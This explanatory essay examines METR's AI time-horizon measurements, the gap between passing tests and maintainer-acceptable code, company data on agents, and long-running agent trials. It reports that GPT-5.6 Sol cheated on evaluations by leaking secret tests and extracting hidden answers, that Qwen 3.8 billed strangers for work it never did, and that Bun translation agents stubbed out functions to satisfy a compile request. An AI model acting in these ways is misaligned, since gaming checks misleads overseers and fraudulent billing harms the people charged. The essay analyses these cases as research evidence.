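Every run had at least three of the five problems. The reviewers, who don't maintain the projects, made a rough guess that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole job.

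Four passing runs are too few to estimate what share of passing code is usable. Even if half of it were usable, all four runs would produce unusable code about 6 percent of the time. The two projects are also unusually strict about documentation and testing, and METR made little effort to improve the agent's setup. The study shows fairly convincingly that tests miss a lot of what a maintainer wants, but the size of the gap between passing tests and producing usable code is uncertain.

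In a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were attempts at 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed the changes as they would in normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68 percent of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

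Many changes were rejected for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others had more serious faults, such as breaking other parts of the program or not fixing the original problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that passed review hardly rose, but many that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and had only quality problems. Neither a test score nor an acceptance rate would show that improvement on its own.

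The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would usually get feedback and revise. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could close much of it. But the maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Automatic scoring can also be too harsh. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well. METR checked for this by having maintainers review some code that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted code for only one of them. At least in this benchmark, automatic scoring was too generous much more often than it was too strict.

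### What the gap would do to a horizon

A horizon can shrink a lot when even a modest share of the work that passes the tests is unusable. If maintainers accept three quarters of the code that passes, an agent has to pass the tests 67 percent of the time to have an even chance of producing acceptable work. On METR's curve, with a β of 0.8, an agent with a forty-hour horizon reaches that pass rate on tasks of about 17 hours. If maintainers accept 60 percent, the agent has an even chance on tasks of just over five hours. If they accept only half, it doesn't have an even chance at any task length, because it would have to pass the tests every time.

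These figures assume that the accepted share is the same for short and long tasks, which nobody has established. The human-written fixes in the maintainer study changed about 17 lines on average, far less than a week's work. Long tasks have more places for hidden flaws, but may also have more thorough tests.

The gap need not affect the growth rate. If maintainers always accept three quarters of passing code, the horizon for acceptable work remains a constant fraction of the published horizon, so both double at the same rate. The growth rates differ only if the accepted share changes as models improve.

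METR found some sign that acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so it could be due to chance. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance appeared to rise faster than test scores.

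### Training on results that a program can check

There is still good reason to expect tested performance to improve faster than usable work, because developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. This training rewards attempts based on the program's score.

If the scoring program runs only the code's tests, an attempt with clear documentation gets the same reward as one with none, so training doesn't directly encourage documentation and may discourage it if writing it uses up tokens. Over many tasks, this would improve the parts of the job that the program checks more than the rest. METR's evaluations use the same kind of scoring, so they would register much of the improvement and miss much of what lagged.

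Kwa argues in a January 2026 note for METR that any task a program can score can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, he says, METR would need tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, and companies have strong reasons to make theirs realistic too.

Models can also learn to get the score without doing the work. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. METR also notes that the wording of a scaffold's prompts can affect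 how often a model cheats, so training may not fully explain the cheating.

A company could deliberately raise its score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original task set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which leading models were improving during 2025, and that a developer could use the public task descriptions to train for them. METR has since added tasks, and the possibility of such training doesn't show that any company did it.

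Training on checkable results may still improve work that is harder to check. A model that learns to debug well probably needs fewer corrections on other tasks too. In METR's maintainer study, the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests barely measure. METR's 2025 update adds that language models could judge qualities like documentation and supply rewards for them, though how well this works depends on how well the models recognise good work.

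### The case against the METR graph

In an article for Transformer, Nathan Witkin criticizes the tasks as unrealistic, raises several other objections, and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's chart. METR did not comment on the article before publication. In the note, Kwa covers many of the same points and concedes several.

Witkin argues that METR should have made the messier half of the tasks its main result, because they are closer to real work. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 percent of them. He is right that the headline figure is flattering. But the 30 percent is a raw success rate, so it depends on the length of the messier tasks as well as their messiness, and it covers only models from early 2025 and earlier. The similar trend in the messier and less messy halves is also evidence against Witkin's broader conclusion.

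Kwa adds two reasons for caution about the choice of tasks. Benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could favour work where progress is about to be fast. OpenAI also found, in a set of freelance programming jobs, that a job's price did not predict whether models would succeed. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, so this finding casts some doubt on the idea that longer work is generally harder for AI. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why price didn't predict success.

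Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 task families that he could match to METR's study, 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public tasks. Memorised solutions would inflate a horizon. METR came closest to testing this effect when it later recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks, which lowered it by 40 percent. That drop is less than one doubling and equals about three months of progress at the recent pace. The recalculation doesn't account for private tasks whose solutions exist elsewhere in some form, so the full effect could be larger.

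His objections to the human times are more mixed. METR recruited many of its testers through its employees' contacts and had about three successful attempts per task, which is a weak basis for claims about humans in general. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR found that people doing tasks of five to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answer. Both facts are good reasons not to take the hours literally.

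Witkin's argument about pay is less convincing. METR paid testers by the hour, so slower people earned more. But the fastest person to complete a task also received a bonus equal to the hourly pay for the average time spent on it. A tester who took 20 percent longer than average would earn 20 percent more in hourly pay than someone who took the average time, but would expect to lose more than that if the delay reduced their chance of winning the bonus by over 20 percentage points. Testers who expected to be fast therefore had a reason to hurry, while those who expected to be slow had a reason to take their time, so the pay scheme could have shifted the recorded times in either direction.

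Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated growth rate if they are larger for long tasks, and Witkin rightly warns that they might be. Experts might finish long tasks much faster than METR's testers did, but they could save little time on tasks that take seconds. If so, horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

Kwa responds that METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even this kind of error would not change the doubling time much. His argument holds up for the long-run trend. If METR overstates the length of its longest tasks fivefold compared with its shortest, and the error grows steadily in between, a seven-month doubling time becomes about eight and a half months.

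Estimates of recent growth are much more vulnerable to error. If task lengths are increasingly overestimated between one hour and forty, with the error reaching fivefold, a measured doubling time of four months becomes seven, and the apparent acceleration disappears. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a version of this objection, that METR lacks measured human times for most of its longer tasks and so may have misjudged the acceleration of 2025. Settling this would require more timed human attempts at long tasks.

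Witkin also says that proper error ranges for the human times would be enormous, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in those times and widened METR's ranges only slightly. The reanalysis accounts for random differences between testers better than for a bias they all share. Witkin's criticisms therefore weaken the hours on the chart, and the case for applying them to ordinary jobs, more than the finding that models have improved very quickly at well-specified software work.

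### Tasks that need judgment

By mid-2026, METR was reporting that AI agents did clearly better on work that was easy to check. In its study of AI companies' internal agents, METR (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding an existing program, finding security flaws and making code faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, acting without being noticed and predicting what an opponent would do.

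Newer models have not clearly removed the difference. METR reports that Claude Mythos 5 also prioritised information poorly on the open-ended research task where it chose poor measures of success. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

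Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks in their November 2026 update that require judgment more directly. In one, a model had to design a new test of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the design. Designing such tests is part of METR's own work, so the scorers knew what they would want to use. The model had to decide what was worth measuring and how a result could mislead, and no program could check whether it had chosen well.

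Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar was a minimum standard, and models improved considerably in a year without yet producing a design that METR's staff found useful.

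A useful comparison would be how often a human researcher's first proposal meets the same standard. Maintainers rejected almost a third of human-written code that their own projects had already accepted, so expert reviewers can be strict about human work too.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a similar task, using a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Scoring an argument takes little time and few steps, so a poor result is weak evidence about whether a model can keep working toward a goal. The task comes closer to testing directly whether a model can judge quality when no program can supply the answer.

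Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to score each attempt, which is slow, and their standards may shift from year to year. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" also has no unit, so nobody can yet compare its speed with that of a time horizon that doubles every four months. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its employees assign to models.

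For sustained goal pursuit, the weakness matters most when an agent has to choose its own subgoals. In the open-source jobs, for example, the projects' existing code showed that a finished change needs documentation and tests, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left at least one of them incomplete. Language models can easily write documentation, and METR notes that a reminder might have fixed each omission fairly easily, so the agent's trouble lay partly in working out what the job included. A project lasting weeks would involve many such subgoals, and a person who had to list them all in advance would be doing much of the planning.

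An agent can sometimes create its own feedback to judge its progress. It can write tests for a program, measure how fast the program runs and try again, and METR's results suggest that recent models do this kind of work very well. It can't test a research direction or a philosophical argument in the same way, so if it misjudges the quality of one, running for longer may only produce more work in the wrong direction.

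Dangerous tasks, like harmless ones, can be easy or hard to check. An agent trying to break into a computer can tell at once whether it has got in, so it gets good feedback on that goal. It is much harder for the agent to check whether anyone has noticed the break-in, and METR found that agents were weaker at that part.

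## Do measured horizons match what AI does in real work?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google both published evidence of how their AI agents do on jobs given to them by the companies' own staff. At OpenAI, agents working without help completed a little under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent with a forty-hour horizon on METR's tests should complete nearly nine in ten of them.

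### How the companies measured their own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, analyses the tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each attempt succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

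METR, by contrast, picks the tasks itself, times people on many of them and lets nobody help the agent. OpenAI's researchers chose what to delegate and could step in when an agent went wrong. Over the preceding six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better, because the remaining tasks are likely easier to check than research work in general, and agents do better on such tasks. People can soon tell whether an agent has fixed a crashed program, but they may never learn whether it interpreted an experiment correctly.

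A second post in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last column of the table below shows what METR's curve would predict for an agent with a forty-hour horizon and a β of 0.8.

| Estimated human time | March | October | METR's curve, forty-hour horizon |
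|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 89% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 83% |

If we treat all the tasks in each group as having the same mid-range length, METR's curve fits both October figures with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, a β of 0.66 and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit any two points, so these results are rough. The 80% horizons are rougher still because they describe tasks much shorter than any in the table.

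Success also varied a lot by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also describes the agents as good at watching tests but shaky at writing core code. Monitoring a run can take a person hours, but much of that time is presumably spent waiting.

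The average success rate can therefore rise even if no agent improves. If agents did only those two kinds of work, increasing the share of monitoring from a third to a half would raise their overall success rate from 43 to 52 percent. Monitoring grew notably at OpenAI between January and August. The company acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate, as well as stronger models, could explain the rise in success.

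Success rates could also stay flat while agents improve, if people respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its leading models, reaches more cautious conclusions. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

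### Are METR's horizons 33 times too long?

Naam compared the two companies' internal data with the horizons expected from METR's tests for the same models. At 80 percent success, the expected METR horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam thinks benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks because they are scored mechanically.

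Naam also compared the internal figures with the best model available from any company on 1 September, whose 80% horizon he put at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same internal figures for the smaller ratios, the METR horizons for the companies' own models were between six and seven hours. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare a model's work with the same model's test results.

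Those six or seven hours are Naam's inference from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and the inference works only if that score and METR's horizons keep moving together. The link between them is fairly loose. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that both sped up in 2024, the index by 90 percent in April and METR's horizons by 40 percent in October.

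Measuring the horizons directly wouldn't remove the uncertainty either, because METR's 80% horizons can double when it fits a different curve. Still, an 80% horizon of six or seven hours is about what we would expect for a model with a 50% horizon of forty hours. Naam's estimate for the METR side of the comparison is uncertain, but it doesn't look unfair.

A bigger problem is that METR and OpenAI may be counting different people's hours. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would take. OpenAI estimates the time "a human" would take, which could mean a researcher who already knows the code. In a small comparison by METR, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would take a newcomer between one and 3.6 hours, and Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to between about two and seven.

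Real requests can also be impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't support, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he received. They matter most at high success rates, because if a fifth of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80 percent. On the possible requests, the agents' October success rates would be about 58 and 44 percent, which would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16.

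Using 80 percent success also enlarges the gap, because moving from 50 to 80 percent shortens the horizon eightfold on the curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures, but less than sixfold with a β of 0.8. At 50 percent success, a forty-hour horizon on METR's tests is still about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated for OpenAI. That gap is large, but METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

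The table gives a simpler test because it requires neither the capabilities index nor an 80% horizon. METR's curve predicts 89% success on jobs of about three hours, but OpenAI observed 46%. If those jobs would take a newcomer five times as long, the prediction falls to 70%. If a fifth of them are also impossible, it falls further, to 56%.

A ratio of 18 would lower the prediction to 45 percent even if none of the tasks were impossible. But that ratio comes from small repairs and is probably too high for jobs that take an insider three hours.

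So the number 33 isn't a sound estimate of how far METR overstates what AI can do, because much of it could come from different units and from requests that no agent could fulfil. But Naam is right on the practical point that someone who gives an agent a real three-hour job and walks away can't expect the success rate on METR's chart.

### How research can speed up anyway

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) seems to point in the opposite direction. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it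 had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main measurement, have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

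METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to separate that help from other causes. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that if only public models are counted, progress could have jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old rate. Including Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation much harder to maintain and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

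These findings are compatible with OpenAI's modest success rates because an agent can save people time even if it isn't reliable on its own. Suppose a researcher has a task that would take her three hours, and an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing it. She spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. On average she spends about two hours and seven minutes, which saves her 53 minutes.

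Delegating saves time when the chance of success multiplied by the length of the task exceeds the time spent on instructions and checking. In this example, the researcher saves time if instructions and checking take less than 83 minutes. If she picks a task on which the agent succeeds 79 percent of the time, her average time falls to about an hour and eight minutes. She gains a lot from knowing what to delegate, and the calculation doesn't require the agent to keep a goal for days.

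The researcher also catches the agent's failures before they spread. In the twenty-stage project considered earlier, an 80 percent success rate per stage gave a 1 percent chance of finishing when nobody repaired the failures. If the researcher does the failed stages herself, the project gets finished, and she does only about four of the twenty stages from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers also run many agents at once. In October, the agents' total running time averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, as The Rundown AI reports, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. Because that time is spread across many runs, it is almost no evidence of how long any one agent can stay on task.

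The agents have taken over some work that used to delay researchers. OpenAI says that attendance fell at the office hours where several teams helped colleagues troubleshoot experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

That division of labour may not last. In interviews for the November post, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said Codex had also helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

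Anthropic's figures suggest that fully delegated work explains only part of the speed-up. By the company's measure, Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counted as leading a task when it completed most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude provided some of the ratings.

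Even if that 26 percent had taken no human time, the same staff could have done only about 1.35 times as much work. Under METR's central figures, AI would account for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, which is a larger speed-up of about 1.7 times. The difference could come from AI's help with tasks that people still led, or from experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to run, or the estimate could be too high. The calculation is crude because research also depends on computing power and the quality of the ideas.

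Work done with AI can be worth less than the hours it would have taken without AI. Epoch AI looked at accepted code changes by 41 core contributors to the public Codex project and had language models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work on 8 percent of contributor-days, compared with 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

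Checking can also become the bottleneck. OpenAI published a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If agents can produce candidate improvements faster than people can check them, the agents' ability to judge their own work becomes more important relative to their speed.

### Are real-work horizons rising as fast as tested ones?

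At 50 percent success, horizons in real work may be growing about as fast as METR's. The horizon calculated from OpenAI's figures rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. If the success curve was equally steep on both dates, the doubling time was between three and four months. METR's recent results imply about four months. The hours on METR's chart could therefore be far too high for real work while its growth rate is roughly right.

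The horizon at 80 percent success appears to have grown more slowly. The same calculation gives an increase from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, though this depends on the curve having really become shallower. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The slower growth may be partly because some requests require things that better programming can't provide, such as permission to read a file.

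Neither comparison is firm, because the tasks changed along with the models. A company could fix this by saving a random sample of real requests, with the files as they were at the time, and running every new model on that sample. The sample should include short tasks, so that estimating an 80% horizon doesn't require extending a curve far beyond the data. It should also include work that researchers chose not to delegate, to show how much of the success rate comes from their choice of tasks.

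Some of the company's researchers would then have to do a share of the tasks without AI, to replace the estimated times with measured ones. Others could grade the results without knowing who or what had produced them. This would take a lot of highly paid researchers' time, but OpenAI's median researcher was already using about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October.

A record of each human intervention would be even more useful than a better horizon for studying sustained goal pursuit. A researcher may step in to supply a fact she forgot to mention, point out a mistake the agent missed, or tell it what to do next. An employee working alone for a week might need the same missing fact. But if agents mostly needed the other two kinds of help, the researcher would still be judging progress and choosing the subgoals, even as agents succeeded at more of the tasks delegated to them.

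## What happens when agents run for days or weeks?

Most AI agents in everyday use work in short stretches, as the brief turns in Claude Code and the frequent interventions at OpenAI suggest. The length of these stretches is a poor guide to how long an agent could keep going. For example, a new model that did the same work twice as fast would have shorter turns without being any less persistent.

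Researchers and companies have also left agents to work for days, or for thousands of steps, with much less help. In these trials, agents have run a simulated business for a year, failed to make money in real businesses, and translated half a million lines of code.

### A vending machine for a simulated year

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests how well an agent manages a simulated vending machine. The agent keeps track of stock, orders products, sets prices and pays a daily fee. None of these decisions is hard, but the agent has to keep making them sensibly over more than 20 million tokens. This is almost the opposite of METR's MD5 task, where a person spends most of the time on one difficult idea.

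The models of early 2025 could not do this reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went into "meltdown" loops about unrelated matters, and they rarely recovered. According to The Decoder, the agent typically misjudges its own situation, for example by believing that an order has arrived when it hasn't, and then either repeats itself or gives up. The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, filled up, so running out of room was probably not the main cause.

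The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Suppliers may overcharge or swap the goods, deliveries may arrive late, trusted suppliers may go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to end up with as much money as possible. The run stops early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

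The agent is told that nobody will help it. It chooses its own products, suppliers and prices, and it has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A slide from an Andon Labs talk lists about 2,000 turns per run, compared with about 75 for a typical task on two well-known programming tests (transcribed in AI Engineer, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an average of $15,515 over five runs. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to the same page. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach the human figure. Time horizons double every four months, but an agent's earnings needn't double when its ability does, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers.

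The score also depends on both persistence and business sense. Andon Labs says the top models all keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and find good prices. The steady tool use is evidence that they stay on course over thousands of messages, which the early models often did not. Differences between the best models' scores may come mostly from how well they bargain.

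A model can end the year with a low balance because it is too cautious, as well as because it forgets what it is doing. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model recognised the test and even recalled details of the paper about it. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it treated the event as a trap. It was partly right, since the test's designers had included such traps. But it bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices.

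### Real shops and companies

*Project Vend* describes a real-world test of the same idea, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic told it to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. The model decided what to stock, what to charge and how to reply to customers, who were Anthropic employees messaging it on Slack. A month of records would not fit in its context window, so Anthropic gave it tools for saving notes, such as current balances and expected cash flow.

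The shop did not make a profit. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes this to accumulated mistakes and exploitable discounts. A second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so the results can't show which changes helped.

People also did part of the work in these early shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that made all the business decisions for seven real vending machines but could pay Andon Labs to help with orders and restocking. In a trial at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a kiosk and a second acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that, even with the second agent, the AI started with $1,000 and went broke through purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

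Trials in 2026 gave newer models more freedom. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* and *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describe two of them, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes a third.

| Trial | Running time | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with an existing phone app | 24 hours | Grow the business as much as possible | Five more users, no new revenue |
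| Seven models with $300 each | 72 hours | Make as much money as possible | No revenue |
| Three models, each with five companies and $1,000 per company | 77 hours | Make the most profit | 12 sales, and all 15 companies lost money |

GPT-5.6 Sol made 1,129 tool calls in its day-long run, about one every 77 seconds. It first made some real improvements to the app, then spent most of the day searching repeatedly for a way to reach customers. In the 72-hour trial, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Muse ran for three times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol but may well have done less work.

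Some agents did respond to setbacks. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. The plan was dishonest and useless, but it involved three parts of sustained goal pursuit: the agent met an obstacle, kept its goal of making money, and chose a new subgoal without instructions.

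In the newest trial, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), nobody could help the agents, but each agent could start sub-agents. The companies could not contact strangers to make sales, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per company. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89.

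According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had calculated that it would make the most profit by doing nothing. Andon Labs thought Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Under these rules, though, an agent that kept trying would usually finish below one that stopped, so the ranking doesn't measure persistence. A person who started a company with $1,000 might also have made no profit after three days.

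The trials are better evidence about choosing subgoals and judging progress, because a new business gets slow and ambiguous feedback. If nobody buys a product on the first day, the price, the advertisement or the whole idea may be wrong, and the agent has to decide which to change. GPT-5.6 Sol had no trouble working for 24 hours, but it spent many of those hours on an approach that made no progress.

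### Half a million lines in eleven days

Software projects have gone much better. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had reason to present the model favourably, but at least one outside company has since launched a service on the new version.

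Before starting, Sumner decided to translate the whole program at once and keep the structure of the old code, so that the new version would look like a direct translation. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents went through the whole program and recorded in a second file how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

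For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once. When they had translated everything, none of it ran. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. The software coordinating the agents divided these errors among them, then did the same with the failing tests once the code compiled.

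Each agent therefore had a small job. The project took 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes). If three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, the average commit replaced less than an hour of human work. Some commits surely replaced much more. Still, a project as large as 150 of METR's forty-hour tasks may never have required one agent to do close to forty hours of human work.

Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days, and it went wrong in ways that the agents didn't correct. Two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, agents began to replace functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. That met his request as worded but worked against the project's purpose. Sumner noticed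 and told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The test suite was as important as Sumner. Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks, and because they were written in TypeScript, they could check the Rust version without being translated. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Agents on this project could always tell whether the work was getting closer to its goal, which the agents running businesses had trouble doing.

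Bun's developers later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed. One came from a Rust command that checks a condition during testing and that the compiler removes from the finished product. In this case the check also contained a necessary step, so the program worked in testing but failed for users.

Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and much of the sophistication is in how Sumner divided the work. GitHub also relied on a person in that role when it rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent. One engineer drove most of that rewrite, which came to more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). That is under 8,000 lines a day, compared with nearly 50,000 for Bun, though the two jobs may have differed in difficulty.

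Rewrites also suit agents unusually well because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Neither project is much evidence that agents could spend weeks building something when nobody has decided what it should be.

### Do models with longer horizons do better on long runs?

Few models have both a published METR horizon and a recent Vending-Bench 2 score. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours and earned $8,018. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about forty hours, according to news reports, and earned $15,515. The model with the longer horizon earned more, but two models are too few to establish much. GPT-5.6 Sol earned $9,619, but its METR result depended too heavily on how cheating is treated to be used as a third point.

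Other evidence suggests that the rankings are inconsistent. A pre-release version of Fable 5 translated Bun, but on Andon Labs' chart from mid-2026, Fable 5 finished the simulated year behind Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, very complex or long tasks, but twelfth place would put it just below Opus 4.6, a model from early in the year, on the scores Andon Labs had published by late September.

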